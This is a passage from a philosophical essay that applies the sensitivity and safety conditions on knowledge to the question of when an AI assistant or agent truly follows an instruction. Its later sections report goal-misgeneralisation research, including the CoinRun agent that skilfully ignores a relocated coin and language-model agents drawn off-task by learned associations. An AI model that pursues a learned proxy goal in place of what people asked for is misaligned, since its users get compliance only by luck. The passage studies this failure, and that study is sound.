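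Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" is also ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is the reason someone acts on, which on an influential view consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons in terms of intentions and plans, which Veluwenkamp takes to be close to motivating reasons.

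Veluwenkamp argues that the condition should concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind it do. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. This interpretation makes it harder to say who is responsible when a system causes harm. Classical utilitarians hold that a moral reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone else, so on their view the operator has no normative reasons that the designer lacks. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

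Sensitivity to an instruction differs from tracking either kind of reason. An instruction is something a person says or types, and it can differ from both what she intends and what would be good for her. A system that tracked her normative reasons perfectly would write to the building's new owner in English, even though she had typed "Answer in French". That might be more useful to her, but it would not be following her instruction in Hart's sense, because he thought an order was meant to count as a reason regardless of the act's merits. Under OpenAI's recent guidance, models should use judgment while staying faithful to what people intend.

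### Acts that needed no instruction

A system that responds well to normative reasons will often do the right thing before anyone tells it to. Suppose a user tells her assistant not to lie to the landlord about who broke the boiler, and the assistant never lies. It would have told the truth anyway, so it is insensitive to the instruction, just as the habit system is insensitive to "Answer in French".

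This is hardly a fault in the assistant. People would keep many prohibitions even if nobody had issued them, and few of us refrain from murder because of the statute. By Shapiro's test, the statute makes no practical difference to people who would refrain anyway, although it may to others. An employer would usually prefer an assistant that is honest anyway to one that is honest only when told to be. Yet the honest assistant and the habit system both fail the sensitivity condition, so failing it does not by itself show that something is wrong with a system.

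A different problem arises when two parties give the same instruction. Suppose the company running the assistant has a standing instruction to reply in French, and the user also types "Answer in French". The assistant would still have replied in French if only one of them had given the instruction. Alspector-Kelly describes a similar case involving belief. A colleague phones someone to say that enough people have arrived for a quorum, and when he gets to the meeting he counts them himself. He has two good grounds for his belief, and would still have held it with only one of them.

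Sensitivity as defined earlier can handle this case, because the system counts as instructed to do A if anyone with the authority has told it to. Removing the instruction then means removing both orders, and without them the assistant might well have written in another language. The problem returns if we ask *whose* instruction the assistant is following. One solution is to remove the company's order first and then see whether the reply depends on the user's. The tester may set aside other instructions in this way, but she must leave the rest of the situation in place, including the letter. Without the letter, the habit system would have nothing to copy and might take the language from the request.

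Some instructions cannot be disobeyed. A text-only chatbot told not to play music will comply whatever happens. Its compliance is insensitive, because it would also have played no music without the instruction. By contrast, every belief in a necessary truth is trivially sensitive, as Melchior (2020) explains in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*. The chatbot's case differs because the instruction might not have been given, even though the chatbot could not have played music. Calling its compliance insensitive seems right, since nobody should credit the chatbot with obedience for not doing something it could not do.

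One of Melchior's own cases shows another advantage of applying sensitivity to instructions. Damien belongs to a satanic cult which teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666, so he correctly believes that 352 + 314 = 666. His belief meets both of Nozick's conditions, although he plainly doesn't know the answer. An assistant that answers 666 to every such sum is equally ignorant of arithmetic. But unlike Damien's belief, which is trivially sensitive, the assistant is insensitive to a user's request for 352 + 314, because it would still have answered 666 if she had asked for 352 + 315 instead.

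Other cases count against sensitivity even as a condition on following instructions. Someone who interrupts a long task to type "Carry on as you were" gets what she wants only if the system does what it would have done without the message. Sensitivity can also fail because of timing. Alspector-Kelly cites Jonathan Vogel's example of someone who leaves a glass of iced lemonade on a patio in 95-degree heat and, four hours later, knows that the ice has melted. If it had not melted, someone would have put the glass in the fridge without telling her, and she would still have believed it had melted.

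Similarly, suppose a user tells an AI agent at noon to pay an invoice at midnight. The agent would not have paid without the instruction, but it would still have paid if she had cancelled at six o'clock in a message it never checks for. Under the rule of holding history fixed for as long as possible, the cancellation is the nearer alternative, so the agent counts as insensitive at midnight. Yet it is clearly carrying out her order. Here it is better to consider what the agent would have done if she had never given the order. Whether it notices cancellations is also worth knowing, but is a separate matter.

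### Instructions with several parts

On Nozick's theory, someone can know a claim without knowing what follows from it. This looked odd in the case of George's hands, but it is a more serious problem when the claim that follows is part of the original one. Alspector-Kelly retells an example from Saul Kripke in which a region contains real barns and convincing fakes, and only the real ones are painted red. A visitor sees a red barn. If it had not been a red barn, it would not have looked like one, so her belief that it is a red barn is sensitive. But if it had not been a barn, it would have been a fake of some other colour, and she would still have taken it for a barn. Simple sensitivity therefore allows her to know that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn.

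A sensitivity test applied only to a whole instruction can miss an assistant's insensitivity to part of it. Suppose an assistant replying to a French letter takes the tone from the user's request but copies the language from the letter. The user types "Answer in formal French" and gets formal French. If she had not asked for that, she would most likely have asked for informal French, and the assistant would have written informally. It is therefore sensitive to the whole instruction but not to the French part, because it would have written in French even if she had asked for English.

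Part of this result is less troubling for instructions than for knowledge. An assistant that replies in French also replies in a human language, which it would have done whatever the user typed. So it can be sensitive to "Answer in French" while being insensitive to something that instruction implies, and this is not absurd. Alspector-Kelly mentions Jonathan Schaffer's proposal that knowledge claims carry an implicit contrast, so that a person may know that the things in a jar are cookies rather than pickles without knowing that they are cookies rather than hallucinations. Similarly, the user's request may explain why the assistant wrote in French rather than English without explaining why it wrote in a human language rather than in none.

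The assistant that takes only its tone from the request is a problem because the user also cared about the language. If she had asked for another language, the assistant would have ignored her. The remedy is to assess sensitivity separately for each part of an instruction that the person might have wanted to change. A long set of instructions for an agent may contain dozens of such parts, and the agent could count as sensitive to the whole set while responding to only one of them.

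### Holding the method fixed

Nozick answered the grandmother case by holding the method fixed, which helps with some of these problems. In the formulation that Melchior quotes, the test is what the person would have believed if the proposition had been false and she had used the same method to decide *whether* it was true. The word "whether" matters because the method has to be able to give either answer. For the French letter, the method has to be a way of deciding which language to write in. Describing it as "obeying the request for French" would make the test pointless, because the system could not use that method without the request.

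This version can separate two honest assistants that give the landlord the same reply, only one of which is following the instruction. The first never considers lying, so the instruction plays no part in its reply and it remains insensitive. The second uses the instruction to decide whether to tell the truth, and would rely on its own honesty only if there were no instruction. It meets the method-relative condition for the same reason as the one with the unused fallback routine.

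Nozick also considered people who use several methods at once. As Melchior explains in a note, such a person knows only if one method outweighs the others and meets the conditions. We can use this rule to decide whose order the assistant is following when the company and the user both ask for French. The dominant influence is the instruction the assistant would obey if the two disagreed. The same rule applies to a system that reads the request and also copies the letter. While both are in French, the reply doesn't show which method is dominant, but it would if they conflicted.

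Relativising to a method does not solve the problem of compound instructions. It can remove the mismatch in the barn case, because the visitor infers that she is looking at a barn from her belief that it is a red barn, and without the red barn she would have a different basis for believing that she is looking at a barn. The assistant that copies the letter's language makes no such inference. It uses the same method in every case, and would still copy the language if the user asked for English. It is also hard in practice to decide what counts as one method inside a trained network, which is part of the wider question of which situations are relevantly similar.

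### Following an instruction and reliably complying

Another reply is that the honest assistant is not following the instruction, but that this does not make it unreliable. On this view, sensitivity is a condition on *following* an instruction, and someone who cares only about reliable compliance may not need it. Raz observes in *Reason & Reasons* that automatic processes which bypass our rational capacities are often the best at getting us to conform to reasons. A driver who brakes by reflex may avoid more accidents than one who deliberates about whether to stop.

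The law makes a similar allowance. On Shapiro's account, as Phillips reports it, it is not clear that a citizen's reason for obeying must matter to the law, and she may obey out of fear of punishment. For ordinary citizens, it is enough that they can learn their duty from the rule. Judges must meet a higher standard, because the rule must also be able to motivate them.

Melchior similarly distinguishes checking something from knowing it, and argues elsewhere that sensitivity is necessary for checking, while leaving open whether it is necessary for knowing. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees can't be used to check whether a room is at 20 degrees, even if it happens to be right. Following an instruction resembles checking because the system must be able to respond differently to a different instruction.

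This reply seems right about the honest assistant. The user who forbids lying wants an honest letter, and an assistant that would have been honest anyway gives her that more dependably, so its insensitivity does her no harm. But a user who wants French today may want English tomorrow, and the habit system complies only while her requests happen to match the language of her letters. The reply therefore narrows the role of sensitivity to cases where people can reasonably ask for different things, since reliable compliance there requires the system to follow what they ask.

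### Refusing some of the alternatives

The remaining difficulty is that it is easy to confuse the claim that a system would not have done something unasked with the claim that it would have done whatever else it was asked. Sensitivity is only the first claim, which is ¬I(A) □→ ¬D(A) in the earlier notation. The second is that I(B) □→ D(B) for every act B in some range R, meaning that the system would have done B if instructed to.

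A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. One system writes in French when asked and otherwise does nothing. It is sensitive to the instruction "Answer in French", but it would not write in English if the user asked. A second system writes in whatever language the user names, and in French if she names none. If she would otherwise have named no language, this system is insensitive to her request for French because it would have used French anyway, even though she can get any other language by asking.

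The choice of R matters because nobody should want a system that obeys every possible instruction. The honest assistant would refuse to lie if the user asked, and the refusal is no evidence that it ignores her. An instruction can be a reason to act without being decisive, as Adams's comparison with a cup illustrates. If someone you love gave you a cup, that can be a reason to drink from it whatever it contains. If it contains poison, you still have that reason, but the poison is a conclusive reason not to drink. Raz's account of obligation also leaves room for refusal. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that, on this account, an obligation rules out failing to act for certain kinds of reasons, but reasons of other kinds can still defeat it.

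Hart's view looks less accommodating, because he thought commands were also meant to be *peremptory*, cutting off the hearer's deliberation about whether to obey. But Phillips reports that Matthew Kramer objects to treating this as unlimited. Suppose Big Bird orders the Cookie Monster to stop eating cookies, and the Cookie Monster is then stranded on a desert island with nothing else to eat. Kramer thinks the Cookie Monster can then reconsider whether to obey. An assistant can likewise follow ordinary requests without deliberating and still deliberate about a request to lie.

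If R includes only instructions the system should carry out, the second condition distinguishes the two systems that the sensitivity condition could not. The honest assistant fails only on requests outside R, such as a request to lie, while the habit system fails on "Answer in English", which is a proper request. But choosing what belongs in R requires a judgment about what the system should do, including whose instructions take priority. An assistant that refuses to write to the landlord in English may be ignoring the user or following the company's instruction to write only in French, and the refusal could look the same in both cases.

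## The safety condition and how much error it tolerates

The honest assistant was a problem for sensitivity because it would have told the landlord the truth even if the user hadn't asked it to. One response is to consider only requests that the assistant ought to carry out. Another is to ask how easily the assistant could have gone wrong, rather than what it would have done without the instruction.

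The safety condition is usually more useful than the sensitivity condition to someone who has to rely on a system. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, an old car breaking down is an easy possibility because only one worn part has to give way, while the writer winning an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres is a hard one because a great deal would have to change first. A driver planning a long trip needs to know about the worn part, but not how the car would behave in remote circumstances. Similarly, the user needs to know how her assistant handles the letters and requests that could easily come up. Sensitivity may depend on a remote situation instead. If the company has told every copy of the assistant to be honest and would never withdraw that rule, the nearest situation without the instruction is very different from the actual one, and what the assistant would do there has little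 bearing on her letter.

The honest assistant has method safety, because in every nearby situation where the user tells it not to lie, it doesn't lie, and it carries out her other proper requests too. But if she could easily have left the instruction out, there is a nearby situation where the assistant tells the truth without being told to, which counts against its act safety. The argument from reliance therefore supports method safety. Method safety must still be restricted to proper requests, because the user could easily have asked for a lie, and the assistant would have refused.

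### Strict and graded tolerance

Williamson and Sosa allow no error anywhere in the neighbourhood. Pritchard allows none in the closest situations and a few further out. His reason, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, comes from his account of luck. Someone is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses her by a metre and luckier if it misses by a centimetre, because less would have had to change for it to hit her. Errors that a slight change would have produced therefore count for more than errors that needed a larger one. If C is the set of closest situations within the neighbourhood N, the two versions of method safety are:

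- **Strict:** the system fails to comply in no situation in N where it uses the same method.
- **Graded:** it fails in no such situation in C, and in only a few in the rest of N.

Suppose an assistant follows every language request unless the pasted letter is longer than forty pages, when it loses track of what the user typed. The landlord normally writes a single page, but he might have enclosed the lease. If that counts as a nearby possibility, the assistant fails the strict version of the condition. It can still pass the graded version, provided the long letter isn't among the closest situations. The graded version seems to give the right result for a tenant who writes twice a month. For a property firm that handles thousands of leases, long letters would be among the closest situations, so the same assistant would fail both versions.

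### Systems that err at random

The heeding system takes its language from the request but has a 5% chance of writing in the other language. It fails the graded version of the safety condition as well as the strict one. Whenever it complies, it could have failed with the same user, letter and request if only the random draw had been different. It is hard to think of a smaller change, so the error belongs in C, where Pritchard allows none.

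Pritchard's own treatment of lotteries supports this reading. He holds that someone can't know that her lottery ticket will lose just by thinking about the odds, because the situation where it wins differs from the actual one only in how a few balls fall. She can know that it lost by reading the result in a newspaper, although newspapers sometimes misprint results and the chance of error may be higher. A misprint would have to get past several stages of editing, so he counts it as more distant. (The encyclopedia objects that one glitch in a typesetting machine is a smaller change than seven balls falling into the right slots.)

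Pritchard applies the same idea to risk in general. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) contrast his view that a risk depends on how close the bad outcome is with the orthodox view that it depends on how probable the outcome is. The two views can give very different results. *Three conceptions of risk* points out that in a fair lottery each possible win is equally close however many tickets there are. By the same reasoning, cutting the heeding system's error rate from 5% to one in a million would leave its errors just as close. The system would still be unsafe, although the improvement would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use it.

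A system with random outputs can pass the strict version if the randomness never affects whether it does what the user asked. For example, an assistant told to answer in French complies every time if it picks at random among French sentences and has no chance of picking an English one. Language models usually give every possible next word some probability, however small, but the software around them can discard the unlikely words before picking one.

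Removing all the randomness wouldn't guarantee safety either. Williamson's example is a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Even if earlier events determine everything that happens, the ball is not safe from falling, because its starting position could easily have been slightly different. A model that always picks its highest-weighted word can be unsafe in the same way if French and English are nearly tied and a stray comma would reverse their order.

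A system with a very small but real chance of error is a harder case. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, consider the principle that anything with a non-zero chance of happening happens in some close world. Physics seems to allow a tiny chance that a dropped marble will pass through the floor. If this principle is true, nobody could know that a dropped marble will land on the floor, and no assistant with any chance of error would be strictly safe.

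If the principle were reversed, so that only situations that still have some chance of happening counted as nearby, act safety would be too easy to meet. By the time the assistant replies, the user has already asked for French, so the chance that she did is 1. She would therefore have asked for French in every nearby situation, and any French reply would be act safe, even one from the habit system.

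A weaker principle than treating every possible event as close says only that events with a *high* chance happen in some close world. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that even this principle causes trouble when many people are involved, though it seems hard to deny that a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. Suppose ten million users each send one request to an assistant that has an independent one-in-a-million chance of error on each request. The chance that at least one user gets a wrong reply is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. By the principle, somebody gets a wrong reply in some close world. Strict safety for every user would require that nobody does in any close world, so at least one user's reply is unsafe. All the users are in the same position, so singling out some of them would be arbitrary, but calling every reply unsafe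 would mean that a user's assistant was unreliable only because so many strangers were using it.

They describe three ways to avoid this problem: assess closeness separately for each person, assess it separately for each belief, or require truth in *most* close worlds instead of all. The first two keep other people's errors from counting. All three allow small risks to add up unnoticed. An agent with a 0.1% chance of error at each step might count as safe at every step of a hundred-step task, yet it would make at least one error in nearly 10% of such tasks.

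The remaining way out is to deny that even a high chance makes an event close, and Williamson accepts a separation of this kind. In the abstract of Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, safety is modal, not probabilistic, in structure. His argument, as the encyclopedia reports it, starts from how people ordinarily use the word "safe". Applied to the assistant, it concerns two inferences:

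1. The assistant ignored her request, so it was not safe from ignoring it.
2. The assistant was safe from error in the greeting, in the body of the letter and in the signature, and there was nothing else to get wrong, so it was safe from error in the whole letter.

Both inferences hold if "safe" means no risk, but they fail if it means a small risk, because small risks sometimes come about and several of them can add up to a large one. Williamson therefore prefers the no-risk reading. To avoid denying nearly all knowledge of the future, he adds that a situation may not count as close if something in it goes against a trend, such as sixty golfers all scoring a hole-in-one on the same hole. A system with random outputs might then pass the strict version if its errors would be freak events of this kind, but a system that errs 5% of the time could hardly pass.

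Williamson's view may be right about knowledge, but it is less helpful for choosing a system. On this view, every step of a very long task could be safe, and the whole task too, even when the task will probably fail. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that separating closeness from chance loses the connection with danger that made safety attractive. For random errors, it seems better to state what chance of error is acceptable over everything the system has to do. The condition then becomes a reliability rate over the neighbourhood, with situations weighted by how often they come up.

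The strict version is still useful for errors with a systematic cause. The assistant that loses track in long letters fails on every one, so a firm that receives mostly long letters can't rely on a low average error rate.

### Passing without following the instruction

Safety is also too weak in some respects. Suppose a company's standing instruction is "Reply only in French", and nobody could easily have changed it. Its assistant cannot read the instruction and writes in French because it can write in no other language. It meets adherence, act safety and method safety without any error. The lottery assistant described earlier failed method safety because it could easily have written in Italian, which this one cannot do. This assistant passes because the instruction is the same in every case in the neighbourhood.

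McBride's chapter *Safety* gives a similar case about belief, which it credits to Kelly Becker. Someone believes that the earth orbits the sun, but only because her religion worships the sun. Her belief is safe, since the earth could not easily have stopped orbiting the sun and her faith is firm, but it seems wrong to call it knowledge. McBride therefore defends safety as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

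The company may not mind that its assistant can't read the instruction, because it wants French and will get it for as long as the instruction stays the same. But if the company opens an office in Leeds and changes the instruction to "Reply only in English", the assistant will still reply in French. The earlier result did not cover this failure, because a change of instruction was not then a nearby possibility. Method safety is therefore enough for dependable compliance within a neighbourhood, but not enough to show that the system follows instructions.

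A system can also pass act safety by doing very little. In *Beware of Safety*, Piller describes a brother who believes that someone has insulted him only when the person shouts obscenities in his face. He is right whenever he believes this, so his beliefs about insults are safe. But he misses all subtler insults, and Piller advises him to become more sensitive to them.

A payment agent can have the same fault. Suppose it pays an invoice only if the user has typed the amount, account number and date twice, identically. Every payment it makes is one she ordered, so it is act safe, but most of her bills go unpaid. An agent that never paid anything would also be act safe, because it would never make a payment she hadn't ordered. Adherence rules out both agents because it requires payment whenever the user orders it. Method safety includes adherence, so it rules them out too.

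Both conditions are needed because they limit different errors, which correspond to false positives and false negatives in medical testing and signal detection, a distinction Piller mentions in a note. Act safety limits acts that nobody ordered, which are like alarms when nothing is wrong (false positives). Adherence limits failures to carry out orders, which are like missing alarms when something is wrong (false negatives).

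How much of each error to accept depends on how much harm it does. Piller observes that people wear helmets on building sites but not armour that would withstand any impact. An unpaid bill usually brings a reminder, while money sent to the wrong account may be lost, so a user might reasonably accept many missed payments to avoid one they didn't order.

### The Halloween party and the atomic clock

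Some philosophers argue that safety is also too strong, because people can know things that they could easily have got wrong. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) discusses a case from Comesaña (2005). Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions but phone Andy at once, so he can move the party to Adam's house, down the right road. One guest seriously considers disguising himself as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him the party is down the left road, and it is.

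Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is. Yet the guest could easily have worn the disguise, heard the same words from Judy, believed them and been wrong. If Comesaña is right, knowledge doesn't require safety.

Now suppose an administrator nearly switches on a setting that makes an assistant reply in the language of any pasted letter, whatever the user types, but decides against it at the last moment. That afternoon, the user pastes in a letter from the landlord, written in English, and types "Answer in French". The assistant replies in French because she asked it to. With the setting on, it would have replied in English. The assistant seems to have followed her instruction, even though it could easily have ignored it.

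Bogardus defends safety against this sort of case by considering when the danger existed. He imagines someone who finds a gas mask just as poison gas begins to come under the door. She was in danger a moment ago, but she is safe with the mask on. The guest was also at risk of a false belief until he decided against the disguise, and that risk had passed by the time he spoke to Judy. Piller makes a similar point about a swimmer blown ashore by lucky winds, who is now safe from drowning even though the winds could easily have blown the other way. On this reasoning, the assistant was safe by the time the user typed her request, because the administrator had already made up his mind. A defender of method safety can add that the setting would have changed the method, so the situation with the setting on doesn't count.

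McBride also counts the guest's belief as safe, but for a different reason. Judy's directions were trustworthy because the guest didn't look like Michael, and his earlier decision ensured this in all close worlds. If he had decided by flipping a coin, nothing would have ensured it, and McBride would say that the guest's belief was unsafe and wasn't knowledge.

Companies often do something close to flipping the coin when they randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Suppose the company turns the copying setting on for half of all conversations, chosen at random as each one opens, and the user's conversation opens with it off. On Bogardus's approach the danger has then passed, but on McBride's the assistant is still unsafe. The disagreement matters less if we judge the reply and the system separately. Bogardus's verdict fits this one reply, which the setting no longer threatened,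 while McBride's fits a decision about whether to use the assistant next week, when the company will assign the setting at random again.

Bogardus then offers a case in which the danger is still present when the person forms her belief. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. A radioactive isotope near it could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she walks in at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, reads the clock and correctly believes that it is 8:22. Bogardus thinks she plainly knows the time. But in many nearby worlds the clock has already frozen and she arrives a minute or two earlier or later, so she reads 8:22 and is wrong.

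An assistant could face a similar threat. Suppose a fault on the server might at any moment lock its language setting on French. The fault has not yet happened when the user types "Answer in French", and the assistant reads her request and complies in the normal way. She could easily have asked for English just after the fault happened, and she would still have received French. The assistant therefore fails both act safety and method safety, at least if the fault doesn't count as a change of method.

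Defenders of safety have several replies to the clock case:

- **The belief was safe, but not safely safe.** On this view Smith's belief was safe, though it could easily have been unsafe. Bogardus answers that if the decaying isotope would also set off a bomb under her chair, nobody would call the chair a safe place to sit.
- **Smith doesn't know the time.** McBride takes this line, and treats the case like the coin flip.
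- **The nearby errors aren't similar enough to count.** Williamson could say this, because he lets judgments about knowledge help decide which cases are similar. Bogardus leaves him out of the argument for this reason, since no example could refute a condition that adjusts to each verdict.

In *Are Modal Conditions Necessary for Knowledge?*, Dacela (2019) distinguishes two kinds of method. Some would have been unreliable in circumstances that almost came about, as in the party case. Others could become unreliable at any time, as in the clock case. He concludes that neither safety nor sensitivity is necessary for knowledge.

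The clock case seems to show that a system can follow an instruction once without being safe. The assistant replied because of the user's request, and a fault that had not happened played no part in the reply. But the case doesn't show that the user can rely on the assistant. Bogardus compares Smith's clock to a sturdy bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. Someone may get across, but the bridge isn't safe to use, and a traveller deciding whether to cross needs to know about Godzilla as well as the bridge's strength. Bogardus's example therefore counts against requiring safety for following an instruction once, but supports requiring it for reliance.

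### Whether safety is the right thing to want

Piller's objection is more general and doesn't depend on counterexamples. He argues that nobody who wants the truth has any reason to want safe beliefs. In his example, a man wakes on his wedding day and sees from his watch that it is ten to nine, ten minutes before the ceremony. He badly wants to know the time, so he shouts to a passer-by to check. But he doesn't want his belief that it is ten to nine to be true, and he certainly doesn't want it to be true in nearby worlds.

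Piller compares wanting the truth to wanting comfortable shoes. People look for shoes that fit their feet, not feet that fit a given pair of shoes. Similarly, the bridegroom wants his belief to fit the time, whatever the time is. To test for sensitivity and adherence, we start from the facts and check what the person would believe. To test for safety, we start from the belief and check whether the facts would match it, which Piller thinks is the wrong way round. He thinks philosophers have confused *safely believing* something, a property of a belief, with *being safe from error*, a property of a person who can tell the relevant possibilities apart.

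The objection also applies to act safety, at least from the user's point of view. She wants the assistant's language to fit her request, and when she receives a French reply, she has no reason to hope that she asked for French. Method safety avoids the objection because it starts from whatever instruction the user gives and concerns whether the system complies. This makes it much closer to what Piller calls being safe from error.

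Piller's objection to act safety is also weaker once we define the conditions over a fixed neighbourhood. "Whenever the agent pays, the user told it to" and "whenever the user hasn't told it to pay, it doesn't pay" are then true in exactly the same cases. The second starts from the instruction, as Piller recommends, and describes something the user clearly wants. Piller is still right that act safety covers only half of what she wants, because she also wants the agent to pay when she tells it to.

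Other people may have good reason to care about the direction that Piller rejects. A bank that receives a payment order from a customer's agent sees the order but not the conversation that led to it. The bank needs to know whether the customer gave the instruction, and act safety entitles it to infer this from the order. The person who holds a belief is normally the one who wants the truth, whereas the party who has to rely on an instructed act may not be the one who gave the instruction.

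Piller's positive proposal is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system. The account he finds most plausible treats being safe from error as an ability, and people keep an ability even when conditions prevent them from using it. Usain Bolt, for example, would still have had the ability to run very fast while under water, where he couldn't use it. Nearby unfavourable conditions therefore don't count against the ability, so the assistant with the threatened server can still tell a request for French from a request for English. But the user would be unwise to leave it in charge of her letters until someone had repaired the server.

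## What each condition says about lucky compliance

In the threatened-server case, the assistant wrote in French because the user asked it to, and only its surroundings made relying on it unwise. Other systems comply without using the request at all. Both kinds of compliance can be lucky, but in different ways, and each of the four conditions detects some forms of luck and misses others.

Duncan Pritchard's account of luck is modal, meaning that luck depends on what happens in other possible worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event is lucky for someone on this account if it matters to her and it actually happens, but doesn't happen in a wide class of nearby worlds with the same relevant initial conditions. For a lottery win, the initial condition is that she bought a ticket. For belief, Pritchard holds fixed the way the person formed the belief. The equivalent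 for compliance is to hold fixed the way the system responds. A French reply to a request for French is then lucky if the user could easily have made the same request and got Italian, or could easily have asked for English and still got French.

Some luck is harmless. Yamada, in *Getting It Right By Accident*, describes Jim, who steps out of a cab and sees a celebrity he would have missed if the cab had stopped a few metres further on. Jim was lucky to be there, but once he was looking, it was no accident that he was right about who he saw. Similarly, a user may be lucky that her message got through a failing network, but the assistant then follows it in the ordinary way.

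Pritchard also distinguishes two kinds of harmful luck. Suppose an archer shoots well, a gust blows her arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. This is *intervening* luck, because it comes between her skill and her success. Now suppose she shoots well on a calm day, but has unknowingly picked the only target on the range without an invisible force field around it. Nothing interferes with her shot, so this luck is *environmental*.

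### A guess that hits

A user types "Answer in French", but a fault stops her choice of language from reaching the part of the assistant that writes the reply. The assistant picks one of ten languages at random and happens to pick French.

This guess fails adherence, because another draw would have produced Italian. It fails act safety if she could easily have asked for English, because she might then still have received French. It fails method safety for both reasons. It fails sensitivity if she would otherwise have asked for English, because the same draw would still have produced French.

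However, a guess can pass sensitivity by luck. Suppose the user opened the assistant only because she needed a French letter, and would otherwise have written to the landlord herself. Without her instruction there would have been no reply, so the random French reply counts as sensitive. The encyclopedia gives a parallel example from Alvin Goldman, in which Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her correct temperature, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her before she forms a belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, although she could easily have read the thermometer and been wrong. Sensitivity is more informative about a system when the alternative is a different request rather than no request.

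### A habit that matches the instruction

The habit system is insensitive to the request, but it meets the other three conditions in an office where letters and requests could not easily have differed. On Pritchard's account, its compliance there is not lucky, because the system complies in every nearby situation. The coincidence is that this office's letters match its requests.

The best-known experiment on such a habit used a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally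 ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Nobody instructed this agent in words. If we treat the reward as an instruction to go to the coin, the agent complied throughout training, and it met the adherence condition and both safety conditions over levels like those in training. It was insensitive, because it would have gone to the right-hand end of the level wherever the coin was.

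Getting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right all produced the same behavior in the training levels, so no one could tell from those levels which habit the agent had learned. To separate reaching the wall from moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one network had therefore learned different habits from the same levels, and neither had learned to value the coin.

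An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes were therefore lucky compliance, even though the test was designed to expose agents that ignore the coin. They think the agent's small advantage over the crude program may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Their proprietary method used unlabelled images from the new levels to propose two possible goals, and a person then picked the right one. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

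More varied training levels also weaken the habit. In the original study, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But a small amount of variety is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of levels in which the habit and the intended goal led to different behaviour. In two of the games, the habit persisted until such levels made up about 10% of training, while in the third about 1% was enough.

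They also proved a theorem that explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose each level is worth between 0 and 1, and the habit falls short of the best possible score only in a share α of the levels. Its average shortfall is then at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If training accepts any system whose average is within ε of the best, it can accept the habit whenever α is at most ε. Similarly, in the earlier comparison, the habit system outscored the heeding system as long as clashes made up less than 5% of conversations.

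Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training methods that search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short and use them more often. In theory, minimising the worst shortfall over all levels rules out the habit, just as strict safety allows no errors in the neighbourhood. These methods usually worked better than ordinary training, but they failed when levels that revealed the habit were too rare to find. In one game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it used a poor estimate of the best achievable score.

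The habit a system learns can also depend on arbitrary details. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. According to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such apparent preferences come from an arbitrary choice of which colour channel the agent uses to detect its goal.

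The coin agent remains a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI model can learn the wrong lesson from training. A related problem affects language models that do receive their task in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In other levels, its behaviour was influenced by objects that resembled goals but served no purpose. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the task in the prompt did not always override this association.

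### Two errors that cancel

Suppose an assistant has one component that reads requests and another that writes replies. One in twenty copies of each component swaps French and German, and the system picks a copy of each at random for every conversation. A user types "Answer in French" and gets two faulty copies. The first passes on a request for German, and the second responds to that request by writing in French.

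This is intervening luck, like the two gusts of wind. Of every 400 requests for French, the assistant answers an average of 362 in French, and one of those successes depends on two errors. In the other 38, only one copy is faulty and the user gets German.

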